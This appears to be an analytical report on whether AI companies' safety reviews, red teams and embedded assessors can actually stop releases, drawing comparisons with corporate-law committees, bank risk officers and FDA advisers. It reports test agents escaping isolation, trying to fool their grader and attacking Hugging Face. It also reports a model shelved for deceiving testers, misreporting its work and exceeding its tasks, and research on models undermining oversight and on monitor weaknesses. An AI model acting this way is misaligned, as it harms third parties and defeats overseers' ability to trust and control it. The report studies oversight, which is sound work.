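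Under the MFW doctrine, a company gets more lenient treatment only after showing that its committee could have refused. With grievance procedures, by contrast, judges came to treat a procedure's existence as evidence of fairness. A regulator could apply the MFW standard to safety committees and give no credit for a review unless, before testing began, the reviewers had the authority to stop the release.

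Delaware's legislature relaxed the rules in March 2025. Supporters of the change thought the case law had made ordinary transactions too slow and too easy to challenge in court. For most transactions with a controlling shareholder, approval by either a committee or the other shareholders is now enough, though a deal that takes the company private still needs both. The protections no longer have to be in place from the start, but a committee must still have express authority to reject a deal.

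OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would fail the MFW standard because leadership can bypass it. The Safety and Security Committee would do better because it can halt a release, though a court would look closely at its members' ties to the commercial company. Anthropic is harder to assess because no public document clearly gives a committee the power to refuse a release.

### Risk officers and bank losses

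Banks provide some evidence on whether the authority of internal reviewers is related to results. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than 70 of the largest US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was, based partly on whether the bank had a chief risk officer and whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid. The index also included the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's and the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

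The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next. Banks that had scored well on the index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

This fits the view that risk officers with more standing prevent losses, but cautious directors may hire a strong risk officer and avoid dangerous loans for the same reason. Like the researchers who studied diversity programs, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each organization with itself over time. Because strong risk officers weren't assigned to banks at random, that comparison can't rule out that a board became more cautious and then both hired a strong risk officer and cut back on dangerous loans.

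The study also measured status more than formal authority. A risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's may indicate whether traders take her seriously, but not whether she could stop a trade. For an AI company, this is a reason to check reviewers' rank and pay as well as their written powers. The comparison between banks and AI companies is weaker for results, because a bank's losses appear in its accounts and share price, while a dangerous model may do no visible harm for years.

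### Vetoes that cost too much to use

Some critics would say that even a final veto can be ceremonial, because using it would do so much damage that nobody ever will. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, makes a related point in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). She expects the real test of Anthropic's structure to come when serving the public becomes costly.

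The power to stop a release is less useful when it is expensive to use. As a rough example, suppose a committee member believes a release has a 1 in 20 chance of causing $1 billion in harm, an expected harm of $50 million. If she can hold the release for two weeks at a cost of $20 million, she should. If she can only replace half the board, which would cost $2 billion in lost staff and investment, she should let the release go ahead, even if she is certain it will cause the $1 billion in harm. A company that gives its reviewers only the second power, which may look impressive in a prospectus, has done little to protect the public.

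This is a stronger criticism of Anthropic's trust than of OpenAI's committee. The trust's main power is to change who sits on the board, while the committee can halt a single release without removing anyone. Halting a release may still be expensive, but companies sometimes accept the expense, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

A veto can affect decisions even if it is never used. In the M&F Worldwide case, the committee never refused the deal, but the buyer had to offer more to get its approval. A safety committee's veto can likewise influence engineers in advance, but only if they believe the committee would use it. They are less likely to believe this if using it would tear the company apart.

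One way to test a veto is to ask its holder what she would do on the first day of using it. She should know whom she would call, which document gives her the authority, whether the engineers would obey her, and how long the release would stay on hold. A committee's veto is more credible if the committee has rehearsed this or already used the veto on a minor release than if its members would first have to ask the company's lawyers what they are allowed to do.

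## Checking whether challenge has changed decisions

A veto that someone has used is more convincing than one that exists only in a charter. To find out whether challenge has worked before, an investigator can collect decisions the company has reversed. Each case needs a closer look, because late software may be the only reason a launch slipped after an objection. A company with no reversals is also hard to judge, because its reviewers may be powerless, or its engineers may expect a strict review and fix their products beforehand.

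### How to code a reversal

Suppose the invented assistant goes on sale three weeks late and the company credits its red team. Before accepting this, someone checking the claim can write down:

- what the company planned before anyone objected, preferably from a document written at the time
- who objected, and when
- what changed, such as the launch date, a feature or a safeguard
- what the change cost in lost sales, extra work or ground lost to rivals
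- what else happened around then that could explain the change

The next step is to judge from these entries whether the company would probably have changed its plans even if nobody had objected. The red team deserves most of the credit if the product was ready and the leak of customers' documents was the only open problem, but little if the engineers were already three weeks behind. When several causes favored the change, coding it as "mixed" is better than guessing.

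It is easy to forget to verify the original plan. A company that announces a delay usually gives the old date in the same announcement, and an ambitious old date makes the sacrifice look larger. A schedule or contract from before the objection shows what date the company had actually planned.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

The dispute over erotic text in ChatGPT shows how hard it can be to attribute a decision to one objector. OpenAI's well-being council objected unanimously in January 2026, and the company postponed the feature in March, citing other priorities. The company's age-detection system, meant to keep minors out, also had an error rate of around 12 percent in internal tests, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*.

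The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* specifies that these errors were minors whom the system mistook for adults, and puts the number of underage users at 100 million a week. If the rate held for all of them, the system would classify about 12 million minors as adults. Even an executive who didn't care about the council's opinion would have reason to delay the feature.

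Later in March, after employees and investors objected, OpenAI turned the delay into an indefinite hold. Investors saw too much risk for a small gain, and employees asked whether the feature suited the company's mission. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that OpenAI was having trouble training models on sexual content it had previously taught them to avoid, and that it announced the closure of its separate Sora app in the same week as the hold. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

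The order of events is evidence against giving the council sole credit. OpenAI announced no change for about two months after the council unanimously objected, and the indefinite hold came only after people with more leverage had complained. OpenAI needs its investors' money and its employees' work, but it can ignore a council that only advises.

But the employees worried about unhealthy attachment and exposure of minors, much as the council had. They may have taken these arguments from the council or reached them independently. Minutes of the January meeting and the employees' own messages could help settle this. On the public evidence, the plan changed for a mix of reasons.

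The reversal probably also cost OpenAI little money, if investors were right that the feature offered little profit. It is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would give up a valuable product because its advisers opposed it.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found an unauthorized way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and looked for ways to fool the system that graded them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models.

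The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face had detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on July 21 that its AI was responsible.

According to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a report from a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover the break-in. The company already had a monitoring tool that could detect what a model intended to do. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had not used the tool on this test because it had underestimated the system. Two employees had warned executives by email about poor monitoring during tests.

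OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, and later let individual projects resume under tighter controls. On August 7 it determined that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold.

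Accounts differ on what caused the pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked it to the model's escape from its test environment. OpenAI cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. Sam Altman said no single event was decisive and pointed to a series of research findings, some of which showed models departing from their intended behavior to varying degrees.

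It helps to code the cause of each measure separately. OpenAI imposed the first restrictions right after the break-in, before it had reached its conclusion about Astra, so the break-in is the most likely cause. The company's own assessment deserves some credit for the strictest controls, which applied to Astra and other cyber-related work, because its Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development at the critical level. The two-week pause is an intermediate case in which both causes were present.

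It is unclear who inside OpenAI pressed for the pause. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) notes that the Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that evaluates severe risks. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders in fields such as cybersecurity and biology reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

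OpenAI reported that the pause caused significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use. This is evidence that OpenAI will bear costs after an accident. The employees' emails are better evidence of whether internal challenge changes decisions, because their warning came before the break-in and apparently changed nothing.

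### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it presented as its next-generation model, in October 2026, but said on September 28 that it had shelved the release. The model was meant to handle complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these two points.

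Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. OpenAI's stated reason for scrapping the launch was this finding by its own testers, and the decision matches the finding. The article describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer conference, when a company would normally prefer to have a new model to show.

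Outside pressure could still have contributed. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations, and OpenAI had just halted some training of its most capable models. Under less pressure, OpenAI might have sold a model with the same test results. But that pressure would apply to every OpenAI product, whereas the test results explain why the company held back this one.

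OpenAI left out much of what an investigator would need, including which two evaluations the model did badly on, whether the company had set a passing score in advance, and who recommended shelving the model. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, welcomed the decision but wanted a way to determine how OpenAI had made it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the information released did not yet show how likely the model was to cause harm.

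The code for what changed may also need revising. If OpenAI retrains and releases the model, the tests will have produced a delay and perhaps a safer product. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. A later reviewer should therefore look for improvement on tests the engineers didn't train for.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

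On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company had raised the safety and security standards it had to meet before training. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

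Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, prompted the delay. If he is right, the delay had some other cause. But the entry for who objected is also blank, because nobody has publicly identified an employee, reviewer or trustee who opposed the November start.

Amodei himself is the most likely source of the change. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must slow the improvement of its models so that work on their risks could keep up. If he acted on his own opinion, he changed the plan without anyone having to challenge him.

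Internal findings may still have influenced him. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, which gave its security staff plenty of evidence to cite. A few weeks earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Either finding could have strengthened the case for waiting, but neither is a recorded objection to the training date.

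The table codes the four cases on the public evidence.

| Case | Who objected | What changed | Cost to the company | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult mode | Advisers, employees, investors | Delay, then indefinite hold | Probably small | Mixed |
| August pause | Two employees, before the break-in | Some training halted, new controls | "Significant", no figure | The break-in and the finding about Astra |
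| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal testers | October release shelved | No figure | Test results |
| Anthropic's delay | Nobody on record | Training moved to January | At least six weeks | The chief executive's own decision |

Only the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have resulted mainly from a challenge mechanism. Counting every delay as a success for internal challenge would have given four successes.

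### The credit for a public delay

Companies can also benefit from announcing a slowdown. Anthropic went public on November 19, raising $81 billion. On the day Amodei announced the delay, its share price rose 15.9 percent to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading can't show that the delay caused the rise, since investors may have reacted to other news, but it does make it harder to assume that caution lowers a company's share price.

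Some observers had read Amodei's September essay in the same way. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto described interpretations ranging from a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale to a proposal that didn't go nearly far enough, but he took Amodei at his word. Denis Newman-Griffis, a University of Sheffield researcher whom the Science Media Centre quoted on OpenAI, was less patient, saying that the more companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see.

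The companies reply that caution costs them money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead over competitors to act on its mission. He called six weeks of lead substantial because the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI spoke of a "real competitive cost" from pausing its most capable models in September.

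This reply is plausible. A model that begins training six weeks late will probably reach customers late, and some may sign with a rival in the meantime. But neither company has published an estimate of the loss, and both have an interest in describing it as large.

A delay can also cost a company sales and still earn it credit. Investors may bid up its shares because they think the delay makes a ruinous accident less likely, even though it reduces next year's sales. Engineers get the same extra weeks whatever the company's motive. Motive matters more for predicting what the company will do next, because a company that slows down for praise has little reason to do so in private. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay were both public, so we can't rule out that motive in either case.

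In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. If he is right, one admirable or shameful decision is a poor predictor of the next.

### What a count can prove

Suppose an auditor examines 20 safety reviews at one company and finds that none of them blocked a proposal. The reviewers may never block anything, but the result is also consistent with their blocking one proposal in ten. Even if they blocked 14 percent of proposals in the long run, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no blocks in 20 reviews. The auditor can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the true rate is below about 14 percent.

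The auditor can do better by comparing two explanations. Suppose a real mechanism blocks 10 percent of proposals and a ritual one blocks 1 percent, perhaps because even executives who ignore their reviewers occasionally drop a hopeless product. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the result of one review doesn't affect the chance of a block in another. The chance of no blocks in 20 reviews is then about 12 percent (0.9^20) for the real mechanism and about 82 percent (0.99^20) for the ritual one.

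| Blocks in 20 reviews | Chance if real | Chance if ritual | What the result favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 81.8% | Ritual, by about 6.7 to 1 |
| Exactly one | 27.0% | 16.5% | Real influence, by about 1.6 to 1 |
| Exactly two | 28.5% | 1.6% | Real influence, by about 18 to 1 |

An auditor who starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely should put the chance of ritual at about 87 percent after seeing no blocks, which is grounds for strong suspicion but not proof. A single block barely changes the odds, so a company that answers every criticism with the same example hasn't shown much. A second block would be far more persuasive.

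The number of reviews matters as much as the number of blocks. One block in 20 reviews slightly favors real influence, but one in 100 favors ritual by more than 1,000 to 1, because a mechanism that blocks a tenth of proposals should have blocked about ten. Outsiders know that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but not how many models and features went through a similar review and came out unchanged, so they can't tell which calculation applies.

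Independence is also doubtful in practice. Twenty reviews of small updates to one model involve the same engineers, the same deadline pressure and mostly the same risks. If the result of the first review nearly determines the results of the other 19, the auditor has little more than one observation, and a single review without a block favors ritual by only 1.1 to 1.

### Changes made before the review

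A larger problem with the calculation is that a respected review may have little left to block. Suppose the real mechanism would still block 10 percent of proposals as first drafted, but engineers know what the reviewers will reject and fix seven in ten of those proposals before review. The observed block rate then falls to 3 percent, and the chance of no blocks in 20 reviews rises to about 54 percent. Seeing no blocks would then favor ritual by only 1.5 to 1.

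More reviews would help, but slowly. An auditor would need about 32 reviews without a block to favor ritual over a real mechanism by 20 to 1, if a real mechanism would produce a visible block in 10 percent of reviews. At 3 percent, the auditor would need about 147. Few companies release enough models to supply that many reviews, and the reviewers, managers and rules would change in the meantime.

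An auditor can instead look for direct evidence that engineers changed a proposal because they expected reviewers to object, starting with early drafts. If the March design for the assistant let it search every customer's files, a message in April reads "the red team will never accept this", and the May design restricted it to one customer at a time, the prospect of review affected the product before the review began. The auditor can also look for safeguards that engineers added before they submitted a proposal, and for proposals they withdrew after an informal talk with a reviewer.

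In the example, counting these changes and blocks together brings the real mechanism's rate back to 10 percent. If the auditor then finds neither in 20 proposals, the result again favors ritual by 6.7 to 1. That ratio holds only if the ritual mechanism's rate stays at 1 percent, so the auditor should leave out changes that engineers would have made anyway, such as the features software teams drop every week because they are slow, expensive or unpopular.

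A dated record of why a company made each change is more useful than a list of improvements. Without one, the company could credit its reviewers with every safeguard in the product, and nobody could show that the claim was false. Comparing reviewed projects with similar ones that weren't reviewed would also help. If the engineers added the same protections to both, the review probably wasn't the reason.

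An engineer who expects a strict review may remove a dangerous feature, or she may describe it so blandly that the reviewers overlook it. The final proposal passes either way. To find out whether she removed the feature or only changed its description, the auditor has to compare the drafts of the proposal with the product as well as with each other.

This influence may be more common at AI companies today than their public reversals suggest. Business Standard, relaying an Axios report, describes employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who worry that their companies' most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Some think the companies may need to restrict access to them. If such worries lead a team never to propose a release, there will be no review and no reversal to count. But the report is only evidence of concern, and showing influence would require a proposal that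 was withdrawn or narrowed.

### A regulator with better records

Drug regulation has fuller records, which make it possible to compare advice with later decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks. The committees only advise, but both their votes and the agency's later actions are public. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the two for 376 meetings at which committees voted.

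The FDA departed from its advisers' recommendation after about 83 meetings, or 22 percent of the total. In three-quarters of those cases the agency was stricter than its advisers. It was more permissive after only about 21 meetings, or fewer than 6 percent. Departures were also more common when the committee was divided, which is when one would expect a sensible agency to rely on its advisers less. The departures therefore don't necessarily mean that the committees are often for show.

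Anyone counting overrides at an AI company should likewise separate them by direction. An executive who adds a safeguard that the reviewers thought unnecessary has overridden them, but she hasn't ignored a warning. The more informative figure is the share of recommendations to wait after which the company went ahead anyway. If the advisers had opposed the product at only a tenth of all meetings, going against them at six percent of all meetings would mean overriding 60 percent of their objections.

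The FDA's agreement with its committees the rest of the time doesn't prove that the committees influenced it. The agency's scientists and the committee members study the same trials, and the scientists send the committee their own analysis before it meets. The two groups may have reached the same view, or the committee may be following the agency. To measure the committees' influence, researchers would need to know which way the agency was leaning before each vote, and the public record of votes and actions doesn't include that.

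The FDA also rules on other companies' products and earns nothing from their sales, so it has less reason than an AI company to disregard a warning. Its 22 percent rate is therefore a poor benchmark for how often AI executives should overrule their reviewers. Outsiders can't yet make the comparison, because no major AI company appears to publish all its reviewers' recommendations and what it did about each one.

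## Checking what challengers can see, publish and safely say

When a company doesn't publish its reviewers' recommendations, outsiders depend on the reviewers to tell them what happened. Anyone judging the review process therefore needs to know what evidence the company let the reviewers see, how far it controls what they publish, and what happens to people who object. The invented assistant's testers could do excellent work and still miss the leak if the company gave them a copy without customer documents. They could also find the leak but have a contract that forbids them to mention it.

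### Red teaming in its early years

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a range of models at the hacker convention DEFCON. Some had a specific purpose, such as finding risks to national security, but more had the general aim of finding "harmful" behavior.

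Access depended on who did the testing. Experts the companies picked had few limits on their time, and two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Some experts also received a version of the model without its safeguards. Paid crowdworkers and convention visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. With so little time, some kept repeating easy attacks, so harder ones may have gone untried.

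Reporting was just as uneven. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behavior, though one team released all 38,961 of its attacks. Companies had a fair reason for some of this secrecy, since a list of working attacks also helps attackers, but that doesn't explain why none of them gave the full cost of the testing. They also often left out how they had fixed the problems, so readers could not tell whether the fixes were good enough.

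In the 104 research papers, "red teaming" meant anything from typing hostile prompts by hand to poisoning a model's training data. Of these papers, 69 covered only risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 covered only behavior that nobody would defend, such as revealing private information.

All six exercises found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. But at the block rates assumed in the earlier calculation, six exercises without a block favor ritual over real influence by only about 1.8 to 1. Also, Feffer and colleagues found their cases through news stories and published reports, and a company that quietly drops a model after testing is unlikely to publish a report about it.

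They concluded that using red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries "verges on security theater". They were criticizing the claims made for red teaming more than the testing itself, which in every case turned up harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They acknowledged that companies might do more than they disclose, and also described a dilemma in choosing testers. Employees have conflicting interests and may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders are more likely to recommend it but usually lack the power to do it.

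### Publishing with the company's permission

Companies have since disclosed more about the terms on which outsiders test their models. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI printed excerpts from its contracts. Testers had to submit their publications for written approval and keep the contract terms confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it cited several that had been published after review. But testers bound by such confidentiality can't tell readers that the company had the power to block publication.

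The same article describes a more useful disclosure. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained a copy to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers could see how the reviewers had changed the test, but not whether they had affected the release.

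In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said that assessors should control their own findings. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what assessors could publish. It adds that the companies feared losing trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

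An assessor with full control over her text may still hold back. After the Hugging Face break-in, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned for two days but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, though they said they had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

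One reason they openly gave was that a harsh report could deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This worry affected how they drafted and edited. The concern is reasonable, and a contract that guaranteed complete editorial freedom would not weaken it, because an assessor who wants to be invited back would still have a motive to go easy on the company.

Access to documents is also of limited use without time to read them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had much worse judgment than human researchers.

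### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Embedded assessors are meant to see what an outside tester can't. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued that examining only the finished model misses the damage a model can do while the company is still using it internally. It also misses the many risks that depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model.

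Two months after Altman promised "employee-like access", OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish some findings.

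According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on any request for further access. It can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because those are the models outsiders know least about.

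The agreement also gives Transluce some ways to resist. It will publish which requests OpenAI approved and declined, and it can say if redactions affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. The committee can halt a release, so Transluce's evidence will reach people who can act on it, even if the public never sees all of it.

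Conversations with employees are more restricted. OpenAI gives Apollo a list of approved staff, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report from Boise State Public Radio. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before they have a substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to tell the assessors in confidence that her manager cut a test short would therefore have to be on the list already.

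Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also told NPR that none of the assessors could use OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other. Without that access, assessors could miss signs of dissent theater, because the messages may include objections that employees left out of formal reports knowing the launch date was fixed.

What employees say is also hard to publish. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Apollo cannot publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls the confirmation an attestation. If the engineer's story about the shortened test appeared nowhere in the records, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule is partly sensible, because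 employees can be mistaken or repeat rumors, but it lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish a claim that rests on testimony alone.

### Whether the terms keep the promise

Critics say the four assessments plainly don't meet Altman's September pledge. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz notes that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded assessor's main job. Korbak, one of the dismissed safety researchers, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, recalled that during his last week at OpenAI he heard assessors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to after Altman's pledge.

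OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments. It expects to deepen these relationships over time and says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI have also agreed on a longer assessment in early 2027, which is to cover how test results inform decisions to release a model. That would bear directly on whether OpenAI's reviews are theater.

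The lack of standards explains why companies offer different terms better than it explains why OpenAI offered less than it had promised. Anthropic also pointed out the lack of standards in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), but four weeks later it gave one assessor much broader access without waiting for a standard.

That assessor was METR. Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The table compares the terms of that access with those Apollo and Transluce accepted at OpenAI.

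| | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internal systems | Selected models, tests and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use |
| Talking to staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI if someone off its list approaches | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues |
| Control over the report | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential or non-public information | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions |
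| Response to redactions | Both can explain how these affected their conclusions | METR can publicly question them |

METR's access also excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and only METR has reached the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A reader told that "independent evaluators" have examined Anthropic's models therefore needs to know which evaluators they were.

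UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison somewhat flatters Anthropic, which chose METR and gives it access voluntarily, whereas a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't end their access when it dislikes what they write.

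Neither company's arrangement has much of a record yet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organization GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A company that expects a report every three months can't easily wait for the assessors to leave before changing its behavior. Six weeks may still be enough to find serious flaws in a set of tests.

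### Disagreement on the record

Anthropic's risk reports are an older example of outside review. The company uses them to argue for its estimate of how dangerous its models are, and METR publishes a separate assessment. The first report, a 2025 pilot, examined whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, whose job is to attack the company's safety arguments, also reviewed that report. METR and the internal team both accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but they disputed parts of the argument and evidence.

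Publishing these objections let readers see where the reviewers found the case weak, but it doesn't show that the review influenced a launch. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and published the pilot report in October, so the reviewers could improve the argument and later reports but could not delay the model's release. Since they accepted the conclusion, they also gave the company no reason to withdraw the model.

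For the pilot, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It tries to mark where its conclusions rest on evidence readers can't see. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 report, that evidence includes internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how employees used the models. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out of the report. Readers have to trust METR's reading of it, which is still better than trusting Anthropic's alone.

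In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and had found several new vulnerabilities. The company's response to a finding like this is easier to check than its response to a dispute about reasoning, because someone can repeat the attack later and see whether it still works.

When a dispute is about reasoning, someone judging the effect of METR's criticism can compare the criticized passage with the next version of the report, and then with what Anthropic went on to do. If only the wording ever changes, the reviewers are influencing the report but not Anthropic's decisions.

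### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors rely on employees to tell them where to look, but employees risk more by talking than assessors do. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced by Financial Express, said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

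The three gave a different account in their open letter. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. They wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for that work as it went along, and that he had made every effort to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. He said he had coordinated this work with board members and executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

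Wang's case concerned an executive's inbox, which she said OpenAI had let her access for recruiting. She said the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

OpenAI replied that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. Outsiders therefore can't tell who is right. Privacy is a normal reason for an employer to stay silent, and the researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct favorably. The most helpful evidence would be the written policies in force at the time and how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information.

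American labor law has a test for cases in which an employer may have had both a lawful and an unlawful reason to punish a worker. *Back to Wright Line*, by the law firm Hunton, describes how the National Labor Relations Board applies it to workers who engage in protected activity, such as union work. The board's lawyers must prove that this activity was a motivating factor in the punishment. The employer must then prove it would have punished the worker anyway. A judge can apply the same reasoning to the researchers, without deciding whether that law covers them, by asking whether OpenAI would have fired an employee who shared the same information with a supplier but had never raised a safety concern.

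### Why a justified dismissal can silence others

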